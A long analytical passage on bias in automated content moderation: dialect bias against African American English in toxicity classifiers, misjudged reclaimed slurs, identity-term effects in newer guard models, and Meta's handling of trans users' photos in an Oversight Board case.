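Davidson and colleagues reached similar results with simpler software that counted words and short phrases. They trained a separate version on each of the five collections and ran it on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The version trained on the 2017 collection labeled 17.3% of the African American English group's tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% for the white-aligned group. Every version flagged the African American English group's tweets more often in at least one category. The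 only significant result in the other direction was for one version's "racism" label, which it gave to 0.1% of the African American English group's tweets and 0.3% of the white-aligned group's.

One careless team can't explain the pattern, because five teams collected and labelled tweets in different ways. Dialect cues may also be of little use for finding abuse. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) discouraged a classifier from relying on these cues, and it lost very little accuracy.

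### How a threshold magnifies a small difference

A modest difference in average scores can produce a large difference in removals. Suppose the scores of harmless posts in each of two dialects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average is 0.30 for the first dialect and 0.40 for the second, and a platform removes anything above 0.70.

That threshold is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.15 = 2.67 standard deviations above the first dialect's average score and 2 above the second's. With normally distributed scores, 0.38% of harmless posts in the first dialect exceed the threshold, compared with 2.28% in the second. Harmless posts in the second dialect are therefore six times as likely to be removed, although their average score is only a third higher.

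| Threshold | False positive rate, first dialect | False positive rate, second dialect | Ratio | Extra removals per 100,000 harmless posts in the second dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.12% | 25.25% | 2.8 | 16,100 |
| 0.60 | 2.28% | 9.12% | 4.0 | 6,800 |
| 0.70 | 0.38% | 2.28% | 5.9 | 1,900 |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 0.38% | 8.9 | 340 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would prevent most wrongful removals of posts in the second dialect, but the ratio between the groups' wrongful removal rates would grow from about six to about nine. A company and a critic could therefore truthfully report opposite changes in the gap, depending on whether they used the difference between the rates or the ratio.

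Standard accuracy tests can miss this problem. One common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier for comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short", in which all comments with "short" got higher scores, toxic or not. Checking each group separately would not have revealed the bias, because toxic comments still usually outranked harmless ones within the group, giving an AUC of 0.93. When they pooled the comments, the AUC fell to 0.79 because some harmless comments about short people outranked toxic comments about tall people. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later proposed measures that compare groups' full score distributions without relying on a single threshold.

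The effect also depends on how a site uses the scores. If it deletes comments above the threshold, it will remove some harmless comments containing the word "gay". If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### Newer systems

Most of these experiments are more than six years old, and their classifiers were small. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) repeated the dialect comparison with toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released. Across 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English. On a separate score for "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

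Half the tweets in African American English scored below about 0.05, so a minority with very high scores produced much of the difference in averages. Still, the false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire counted all 20,000 tweets as harmless without checking them, so any real abuse in the samples would distort those rates. Toxic-bert's developers now recommend their newer Detoxify library, which the study did not test.

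Ghimire blames the scarcity of African American English in the training data, which supposedly leads the classifier to associate unfamiliar wording with profanity, but the study did not test that explanation. It seems to conflict with the finding by Davidson and colleagues that the dialect was over-represented in their 2017 collection. In both cases, though, the classifier has too few harmless examples of the dialect to learn from.

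The results on identity terms concern what a text is about, and they are less consistent for newer systems. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* covers Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Google, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Its main measure divides the false positive rate for texts about one group by the rate for the whole dataset, so a value of 2 means that texts about that group are wrongly flagged at twice the overall rate. For services that give only scores, it compares typical scores in the same way.

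On short artificial phrases that differed only in the identity term, OpenAI's service flagged those with LGBT terms 3.59 times as often as average, and Perspective flagged them 3.6 times as often. Because OpenAI had trained its service on phrases of this type, it flagged none for most other groups. Llama Guard (0.89 times the average) and Claude (0.70) flagged the LGBT phrases less often than average. Seven years after Jigsaw's researchers described the problem, a word like "gay" still raised scores in some systems but not all.

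Mentioning race raised the odds of a wrongful flag from Llama Guard and OpenAI's service, and mentioning white people raised them more than mentioning non-white people did. These results come from a statistical model of the whole collection, which included comments, tweets and plot summaries, and the model adjusted for each text's length and other identity labels. For Llama Guard, mentioning non-white people multiplied the odds by about 2.4, and mentioning white people multiplied them by about 3.3. For OpenAI's service, the figures were 1.4 and 1.6. Perspective gave harmless texts about non-white people lower scores than comparable texts. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service may be reacting to race as a subject, which would still affect Black users more if they write about it more.

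The audit's categories are too broad to show much about Black or trans users. "Non-white" combines Black people with many others, and "LGBT" does not separate trans people from gay people. The audit also takes most of its judgments about what is harmless from earlier labellers. If they wrongly marked a post about gay people as toxic, the audit would count flagging it as correct, so it may understate the errors.

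Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether seven systems agree with one another. The systems included Perspective, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they built 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", a neutral name or slur for a group, and usually a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to exclude or harm the group.

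The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or personal interests. The same hateful sentence about "woke people" received widely different scores, according to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*. Agreement doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because seven systems trained on similar data could share the same mistake. Most of the sentences were also hateful, so the study is better evidence of uneven protection than of wrongful removal.

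A minority of the sentences were neutral or positive, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of the compliment, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether those flags were false positives depends on the platform's rules, since some platforms ban slurs in any context. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in the study, and platforms rarely reveal which systems they use.

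None of these systems had information about who wrote a text, but chatbots sometimes do. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two chatbots refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none when the requests were in African American English. How a model responds to a user's stated identity therefore does not show how it responds to dialect.

### Doubts about the software that identifies dialect

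Almost all the dialect results depend on one piece of software published by Blodgett and colleagues in 2016. They matched tweets that had a location with census figures for the surrounding neighbourhood, then identified the words associated with each population. The software uses those words to estimate how closely a tweet's language resembles that of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods.

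One of the sample tweets that Ghimire prints as African American English consists entirely of "Smh", an abbreviation of "shaking my head" that people of every race use. The software gave it a 90% probability of being in that dialect. As in Instagram's internal test, random mistakes like this would make a real gap look smaller.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic mistake could have the opposite effect, for instance if the software identified African American English by the same slurs and swear words that a toxicity classifier treats as abuse.

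The survey of Twitter users avoids this problem because respondents reported their own race. As the table above shows, the gap between Black and white users was smaller than the gap between dialects but did not disappear. The gap between users should be smaller even if the software is perfect, since many Black people tweet mostly in standard English. But these results are for classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. Because the tweets had no labels, the results confirm a difference in scores but not in errors.

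### How much of the gap is swearing

These classifiers may be responding to swear words, which are more common in the tweets that the software picks out. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, once for "bitch" and once for the form of the n-word that ends in "a", which many Black speakers use casually.

Most of the racial differences shrank and some reversed. Among tweets containing the n-word, for example, the classifier trained on the 2017 collection labeled 57.8% of those in African American English as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of those in white-aligned English. But it labeled nearly all the remaining tweets from both groups "offensive", so almost every tweet containing the word was flagged.

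The classifier trained on the 2017 collection flagged 22.2% of tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of those in white-aligned English, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Based on the published figures, these two words explain no more than about a quarter of that difference. They appeared in at most 4% of the tweets in African American English and at least 0.5% of those in white-aligned English, so even if every tweet containing them was flagged, they would account for about 3.5 points.

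Other swear words could explain more. Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a given word, measured the correlation between dialect and labels again, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost every correlation remained, except that the correlation between African American English and the label "hateful" in the 2018 collection fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the n-word. But removing one word at a time can't rule out the combined effect of several words, and neither study removed all the swearing at once.

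Swearing alone also doesn't always trigger a classifier. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but misjudged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The models' training data probably included many examples of friendly swearing but far fewer of slurs used among friends.

Even if swearing causes part of the gap, that does not make the flags correct. A post that a hate speech classifier flags for "his ass" is still a false positive unless the site's rules also ban profanity.

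### Artificial sentences and real posts

Artificial sentences let researchers change one word and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible with real posts. But they can be very unlike anything a person would write. One dataset in the audit of five services contains phrases such as "hug gay" and "hug male". A service that misjudges "hug gay" may correctly assess an ordinary post about someone's boyfriend, so the ratios of 3.6 for LGBT terms are weak evidence of how often gay users lose real posts.

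Real tweets in African American English differ from other tweets in subject, mood and audience as well as dialect, which makes the effect of dialect hard to isolate. Comparing real tweets with their translations reduces this problem while still using language people actually wrote. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes 17,479 tweets that an AI model translated from African American English into standard English. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the translations. When six open language models classified each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, they gave the original and its translation different labels in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

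Some of those differences come from imperfect translation. The study also measured the models' preference for standard English continuations and found that grammar triggered it most, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". This is evidence of a dialect effect separate from swearing. However, the models were not moderating posts, and a preference for standard grammar may not lead to removals.

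The same paper cites research suggesting that tests using artificial African American English understate how poorly models handle the real dialect. A rule-based converter can turn "I am not bothering anyone" into "I ain't bothering nobody", but it will miss much of the slang, spelling and rhythm of a real tweet. A moderation system could therefore pass a test built from such conversions and still fail on real posts.

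## Whether moderation systems recognise reclaimed slurs

Suppose a gay man posts "You queers are never on time" under a photo of his friends, and a stranger later posts the same sentence there as an insult. For the man and his friends, "queers" is a reclaimed slur. A classifier that receives only the sentence gives both posts the same score, so if the platform's rules allow the first and forbid the second, it will get one of them wrong.

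The rest of the sentence often shows whether a slur is reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues quote two examples from an older test, "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights", and few readers would need to know who wrote either to judge it. A system that misjudges those sentences is poor at interpreting text, whereas one that misjudges the joke about lateness may interpret text well but lack information about the author. These problems need different fixes, but most studies of reclaimed slurs don't separate them.

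### Clear cases

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test texts and kept only those with a clear answer, meaning that at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label. The final set had 3,728 texts, including 81 harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two classifiers they built on BERT, an open language model, and trained on the 2017 and 2018 tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had also used. The table shows how many of the harmless uses each system correctly did not flag.

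| Reclaimed slur | Texts | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word, ending in "a" | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two forms of the anti-gay f-word | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "queer" | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| "bitch" | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 81 | 32 (39.5%) | 27 (33.3%) | 23 (28.4%) | 15 (18.5%) |

Most systems got nearly every use of a given word right or nearly every use wrong, as happens when a system judges a text by that word alone. SiftNinja was the extreme case, catching only 9% of the hateful texts in the whole test but flagging every reclaimed slur except "bitch".

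The one good result on the n-word offers limited reassurance because Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as not hateful. In the 2017 collection, a tweet could be "offensive" without being hate speech. A platform that also removes offensive posts might therefore still have removed those 17 texts.

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied toxicity scores for tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers point to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people trade partly to cope with hostility from outside.

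A site that removed tweets by Perspective's toxicity score alone would have removed more from some drag queens than from white nationalists. The comparison doesn't give an error rate, though, because the score is meant to measure rudeness. A white nationalist can argue politely for something vile, and some of the drag queens' tweets may have been rude to people who didn't understand the joke.

### The same words from a different author

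*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) included the identity of a post's author in its test. "Gender-queer" is the paper's umbrella term for trans and non-binary people. The researchers started with 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet contained a slur that seemed to be used without hostility, and the open classifier Detoxify had scored each as highly toxic. The researchers then swapped eight different LGBTQ slurs into each tweet.

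Two of six trans or non-binary annotators judged each version under two assumptions about its author. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% when they assumed the author was an outsider.

That gap reflects the annotators' instructions as well as their own reactions. Their definition of harm listed nine acts that counted only when an outsider did them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority. Only two acts counted no matter who did them: making someone reasonably fear injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. A rule about reclaimed slurs can therefore be written down, so long as whoever applies it knows who is speaking.

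The language models mostly didn't distinguish harmful from harmless texts by in-group authors. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful texts, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. If 15.5% of all the texts were harmful, GPT-3.5 must have flagged about four in five of the harmless ones. By the same calculation, Meta's Llama 2 flagged about 70% of them.

Telling Llama 2 that an in-group member had written the post barely changed its results. Adding four worked examples with explanations reduced its estimated false positive rate much more, to about 21%, and reduced GPT-3.5's to about 37%. GPT-3.5 still caught 90% of the harmful texts, while Llama 2 caught 78%, down from 90%.

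Those improvements are hard to see in the paper's headline figures, which are F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the system flagged), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect system scores 1. Dorn and colleagues stress that no model scored above 0.24 on 464 texts with wording, such as "some of us", that clearly implied an in-group author.

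F1 is a poor guide when almost none of the texts are harmful. Every recall figure for those texts is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. Mistral scored 0.24 when given the worked examples. It caught five of the 15 harmful texts, and 19% of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged roughly 21 of the 449 harmless texts, or 5%. GPT-3.5 without help had an F1 of 0.10 and flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The two scores look similarly bad, but Mistral would wrongly flag a trans user's posts far less often, although it also missed ten of the 15 harmful texts.

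Dorn and colleagues have better evidence that the models relied on the slur itself. Without extra context, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, which depended far more on how the slur was used.

All of these texts came from tweets that a classifier had scored as highly toxic, so the error rates apply to difficult posts and would be lower for trans people's posts overall. Swapping in slurs may also have produced some sentences that nobody would say.

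### When members of the community disagree

Dorn and colleagues discarded 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) kept and studied such disagreements. They chose 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word ("bitch"). Six people annotated the n-word posts, another six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. All the annotators belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they worked on.

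The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. Averaged over all questions, alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

Some of those questions asked for fine distinctions, such as whether a slur appeared as sarcasm or recollection. Annotators might well disagree on these but agree about which posts to remove. The more useful question for moderation is whether they would want a system to report the post as hate speech, which they answered twice, once for each kind of author.

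| Word | Would report if the author is in the group | Alpha | Would report if the author is an outsider | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 24% | 0.17 | 54% | −0.06 |
| f-word | 29% | 0.17 | 56% | 0.24 |
| b-word | 41% | 0.20 | 56% | 0.25 |

On average, annotators would report far fewer n-word posts by Black authors than by outsiders, but they often disagreed about individual posts. For n-word posts by Black authors, an alpha of 0.17 means that two annotators gave the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with 63% expected by chance. They mostly agreed because both usually said they would not report a post, and they agreed little about which posts they would report.

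Interviews with seven annotators suggest some reasons why annotators disagree. One trans person did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans. People who had grown up outside the United States had learned different rules for using the same words. Missing context also contributed. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

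The study's design may have added to the disagreement. The annotators received no training, and some spoke English as a second language. A few posts didn't contain a slur, such as one about smoking 20 "fags", British slang for cigarettes. The researchers recruited the 21 annotators through groups for people who work in AI and don't claim that this sample represents anyone else.

The earlier studies are consistent with this. Dorn's annotators had a detailed definition of harm and agreed on 83% of texts by in-group authors. HateCheck's annotators, who labelled sentences written to be clear, agreed almost perfectly. Researchers can reduce disagreement by tightening the definition or leaving out difficult posts. A platform has to decide about every post. It can tighten its definition too, but users may then disagree with that definition.

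### What this does to the idea of a false positive

If a rule bans slurs "used to demean" and six Black readers split three to three on whether a post demeans anyone, neither the rule's wording nor the readers' judgments can settle whether removing the post was a false positive.

Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by taking a vote, but the voting rule can change the result. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their annotators' verdicts under two rules. One counted a post as hate speech if at least one annotator would report it, and the other only if a majority would. For n-word posts by supposedly Black authors, the gap between Perspective and the annotators was 0.74 under the majority rule but 0.27 under the one-annotator rule, so the choice of rule alone could cut Perspective's apparent error by more than half. For the b-word, the gap was nearly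 the same under both rules, at 0.38 and 0.36 respectively.

Although annotators disagree about some posts, removing a post that all six would keep is a mistake under any voting rule. It makes sense to report these removals separately from removals of posts that split the annotators, which are a gray area. Platforms would also have to decide whose votes count. A panel of gay men and a panel of trans women might reach different verdicts on the f-word, and a rule that refers to "the LGBTQ community" doesn't specify which verdict to follow.

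Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post, without needing a vote. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if the author was an outsider. Perspective gave no n-word post a score below 0.40. The exact gaps mean little, because a Perspective score is not a reliable estimate of how many people would object. But the scores were the same in both comparisons, and they were much closer to the share who would report the post when the author was an outsider. For the f-word, the two gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller for in-group authors.

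### Newer systems on the same posts

With Perspective about to close, Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test possible replacements. They tested four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). They checked whether each one labelled a slur "reclaimed" or "derogatory" as most annotators had.

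The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three words, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of the two labels. Systems built for moderation did not perform consistently better or worse than the others.

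Agreement between the systems and the annotators was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where nearly every system had a negative kappa and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. That conclusion is less secure because the annotators also agreed least with one another on the n-word. On whether a use was reclaimed, the question that supplied the labels, alpha among the annotators was −0.025 for the n-word, 0.096 for the f-word and 0.211 for the b-word. When six people agree no more often than chance, their majority verdict depends heavily on which six took part, and even an excellent system could not match it reliably.

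The conversion to two labels also caused problems. Annotators had chosen between two kinds of reclamation and "neither", and Chance and Chang treated "neither" as derogatory. A post about cigarettes fits "neither" but insults nobody. Annotators also called the n-word derogatory in 276 of 600 judgements but chose "neither" in only 161, so at least 115 judgements described the same use as both reclaimed and derogatory. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the question about reclamation assumed a Black author and the question about derogation made no assumption about the author. People can also insult a friend with a slur they have reclaimed. But a model that answered "derogatory" for such a post could be marked wrong even though the annotators had also called it derogatory.

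The models' task was also harder than the annotators', because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt did not include this information.

The systems' flag rates are firmer evidence because they don't depend on separating the two labels perfectly. Llama Guard 3 flagged n-word and f-word posts at high rates even when most annotators considered the use reclaimed, and it classified both reclaimed and derogatory posts as "hate". WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

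WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check requests that people send to chatbots, not posts to friends, so Chance and Chang had to read its verdict "harmful request" as "derogatory". Their result is a good reason not to install WildGuard on a social network, where a system that flags every post containing one of these words does no more than a word list would. It is not evidence that WildGuard is bad at checking chatbot requests.

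### How a definition raised the score but not the skill

ShieldGemma takes its policy as text, so Chance and Chang could add a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its F1 score, which in their study measures how well a system finds reclaimed uses, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Dorn and colleagues used F1 to measure how well a system finds harmful uses.

The added sentence lowered ShieldGemma's violation scores for both kinds of post. An example with ten invented posts shows how that can improve F1. A post counts as "reclaimed" if ShieldGemma scores it below 0.5, and in this example the added sentence lowers every score by 0.13.

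| | Six reclaimed posts | Four derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.57, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.72, 0.58, 0.42 |
| With the added sentence | 0.67, 0.57, 0.47, 0.44, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.45, 0.29 |

Under the original policy, the system recognises two of the six reclaimed posts and lets through one of the four derogatory ones, for an F1 of 0.44. With the added sentence, it recognises four and lets through two, and F1 rises to 0.67. The system still ranks the posts in the same order, so a moderator could have produced the same verdicts under the original policy by raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.63.

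This kind of change raises F1 because most of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have an F1 of about 0.74 on Chance and Chang's set of posts, higher than ShieldGemma's, but it would let through every insult.

The real shift was less uniform than the invented one. On average, scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory posts, so the sentence helped reclaimed posts more. But on the n-word the drops were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and on the b-word scores fell more for derogatory posts (0.05, against 0.02 for reclaimed ones). Most of the extra drop for reclaimed posts probably came from the f-word. Comparing how well ShieldGemma ranked the f-word posts before and after the change would show whether it had improved on them.

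Among the general-purpose models, definitions in the prompt brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' labels but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away. The models' written explanations changed more consistently, because they reused the prompt's vocabulary. Words such as "camaraderie" and "pride" appeared in the explanations only when the prompt included them. "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became the most distinctive term in the models' reasons for calling n-word posts *derogatory*. A fluent explanation in the language of the policy is therefore not proof that the model applied the policy.

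The results for Omni-Moderation need checking before anyone relies on them. Chance and Chang describe it as a service that returns a probability for each category of harm, but they also credit it with written labels and explanations, which such a service would not produce. A general-purpose model may have written that text, since the results closely resemble GPT-4o's and Chance and Chang mention an "integrated configuration" without explaining it. A check could start with OpenAI's documentation of what the service returns.

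### What better models could and couldn't fix

The general-purpose models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. None of the studies tested a model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Sabadin and colleagues, who ran HateCheck on guard models from 2025. The smallest, Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. That is a lower rate than any of the four systems Röttger and colleagues had tested, but still about half of a set of clear cases. Of the harmless English texts of all kinds, the small model flagged 41% and a version more than ten times as large flagged 26%. A third model, PolyGuard, flagged 61%, so a larger or newer model doesn't necessarily flag fewer harmless texts.

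Stronger models should do better on posts that require knowledge of dialect or culture. Perspective gave a very high score to the post about cigarettes, and it apparently didn't recognise a paraphrase of a song by the rapper Noname that contained the n-word. A model trained on more British English and song lyrics could get both right.

A moderation system cannot tell from the text of "You queers are never on time" whether the writer is queer. Chance and colleagues reject using software to estimate each writer's race or sexuality because it would support surveillance. It would also expose people who have not come out, and it would fail whenever the guess was wrong.

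A platform can also use evidence that doesn't require guessing anyone's identity, such as how people react to a post. The post is probably affectionate if the friends in the photo reply with jokes of their own, and probably not if they block the author. Neither the annotators in the 2026 study nor the models were given this evidence, because every test described here used isolated texts. Repeating the tests with the replies included would show how much of the disagreement comes from missing context.

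## Why trans users' posts are removed as sexual content

Suppose a woman and a non-binary person (someone who is neither exclusively a man nor a woman) post similar photos of their bare chests on Instagram, and the non-binary person mentions their gender in the caption. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), only the woman's photo would have broken the nudity rule under the guidance Meta's reviewers were using in 2022. A classifier that receives only the image has to give both photos the same score, so it will get one of them wrong. Text classifiers have the same problem with reclaimed slurs.

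### Reading a body as male or female

Meta allows bare male chests but bans "female nipples", with some exceptions. It did not explain in the public rule whether "female" referred to sex recorded at birth, gender identity or appearance.

A nudity classifier learns a rule against female nipples from labelled pictures. Because the labels depend on sex, it must learn visual signs of sex, such as the shape of a chest and perhaps a face or hairstyle, and it will probably be least reliable on combinations that were rare in those pictures. A trans man who has not had surgery may have both a beard and breasts. Tape over the nipples covers what the rule bans but leaves the shape of the chest and a lot of bare skin visible. A photo taken before top surgery, which removes breast tissue to create a flatter chest, may show exactly what the classifier has learned to detect, and only the caption explains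 why the chest is shown.

Human reviewers can read the caption, but Meta's guidance required them to judge quickly whether the chest looked female, what gender the person was, whether the photo showed them before or after an operation, which operation it was, and how much scarring was visible. If the context was unclear and the person looked female, reviewers applied a "default to female" principle. The guidance allowed nipples in an explicitly non-binary or female-to-male context, but banned a trans woman's nipples after breast augmentation unless there was scarring over them.

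Three invented photos show how differently a removal can come about under that guidance.

| Photo | What the rules provided | If Meta removed it |
|---|---|---|
| A trans woman shows her breasts after augmentation, with no scars over the nipples | Forbidden | Correct by the written rule, so any objection is to the rule |
| A non-binary person with taped nipples writes that top surgery is next month | Allowed | A false positive |
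| A trans man who has not had surgery posts a shirtless beach photo without a caption | The public rule did not define "female", and the internal default depended on how he looked | A gray area |

Better training for reviewers would help the non-binary person, but it would make reviewers more likely to remove the trans woman's photo. To help the trans man, Meta would need to define "female" and publish the definition.

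### Two posts by the same couple

The Oversight Board's case concerned a couple in the United States who identify as transgender and non-binary and share an Instagram account. In 2021 they posted a photo of themselves bare-chested in a pond, with tape over their nipples. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, the caption announced that one of them had a date for top surgery and directed readers to a fundraiser on Patreon, where people pay creators by subscription.

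Meta's software first rated the photo as unlikely to break a rule and left it up without human review. Three users then reported it for pornography and self-harm, but human reviewers found no violation. After a fourth report, another reviewer removed it for sexual solicitation, which means offering or asking for sex.

The couple's second post, from 2022, contained several pictures. In one, the partner awaiting surgery covered their nipples with their hands while the other partner was clothed. Others showed T-shirts the couple were selling to help pay for the operation, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post with a Photo*. Software flagged this post twice, and reviewers cleared it both times. Two users reported it, and software closed both reports. Then software flagged it a third time, and a reviewer removed it, again for sexual solicitation.

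The couple appealed to Meta, whose reviewers did not restore either post, and then to the Board. After the Board selected the cases and asked Meta to justify the removals, Meta called them "enforcement errors" and restored both posts.

Most of the reviews before the appeals were correct. But a post that is kept up can be flagged and reviewed again, while a removal stands unless the user wins an appeal. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly removing a permitted photo, and their mistakes were independent, the photo would have a 34% chance of being removed after four reviews. The Oversight Board also concluded that repeated reports and reviews make a mistaken removal more likely.

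Meta could not explain why its reviewers had treated these posts as solicitation, but its internal guidance may explain why. The public rule on implicit solicitation required both an offer or request for sex and something sexually suggestive. Internally, Meta counted links to social media profiles and to subscription sites such as Patreon as an offer or request. Its list of suggestive poses included bare female breasts covered by hands or objects. The couple's chests were covered by tape and hands, which kept the photos within the nudity rule. But a reviewer who read their chests as female could count the covered chests as suggestive and conclude that a medical fundraiser met both requirements for solicitation.

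The Board found that the posts broke neither rule. The captions made clear that the people pictured were not women, and nothing in the photos was sexually suggestive. Meta acknowledged that even uncovered nipples would have been allowed in this context. The Board saw a wider problem than mistakes by two reviewers, because Meta had admitted that an "overly-technical application" of its guidance led to wrongful removals.

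The Oversight Board made three recommendations. Meta should write clear criteria for nudity that do not discriminate by sex or gender, after fully assessing their effect on human rights. It should explain to the public what counts as an offer of sex and as a suggestive pose. It should also make its internal guidance on solicitation match the public rule.

### What Meta has changed since

In June 2023 Meta agreed to carry out all three recommendations "in part". It promised to do a focused internal review of the nudity policy instead of the full assessment, and to match its guidance on solicitation to the public rule. It was reluctant to publish examples of solicitation, partly because they could help people evade the rule.

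Meta's nudity rule has become stricter. On 14 May 2025 Meta changed "uncovered female nipples" to "visible female nipples" and added restrictions for users under 18, according to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025). Under Meta's current *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy, users under 18 cannot see photos of nudity covered only by an opaque object. That would presumably include photos of the couple's taped chests.

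Meta later changed its rules so that only adults can see images from gender confirmation surgery that show genitals or female nipples, and only behind a warning label. Images of female nipples after a mastectomy carry a label but no age limit. A 16-year-old can therefore see a cancer patient's chest after surgery but perhaps not a trans man's after a similar operation, depending on whether Meta counts his nipples as female, which is still unclear from the rule. Counts of removed posts would not include these age-restricted images, although the limits keep information about surgery from trans teenagers.

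### The case for a sex-based rule

Meta's main argument for treating female nudity differently is consent. A reviewer usually cannot tell from a topless photo whether the person in it agreed to its publication. In surveys cited by a United Nations expert whom the Oversight Board quotes, 90% of the victims of non-consensual sharing of intimate images were women. Removing such photos by default protects a woman who doesn't yet know that a former partner has posted hers. Meta also has software that blocks reposts of non-consensual images, but someone has to identify the first copy.

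The policy is also meant to protect children when a reviewer can't judge the age of the person pictured. Warning labels and age limits control who sees a photo, but they do not protect a child who appears in it.

Meta adds that allowing all nudity could harm trans people too, because a leaked photo can reveal that someone is trans. In the case about indigenous women, it told the Board that any new exception would be difficult to enforce with its current technology.

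The consent argument is strong for a photo posted by someone else, but much weaker for a couple's picture of themselves, posted on their own account with a caption about their own surgery. An impostor could copy such a post, so Meta would still need a quick way to deal with complaints. The Board pointed out that Meta already has separate policies against non-consensual images and child exploitation, and could strengthen them.

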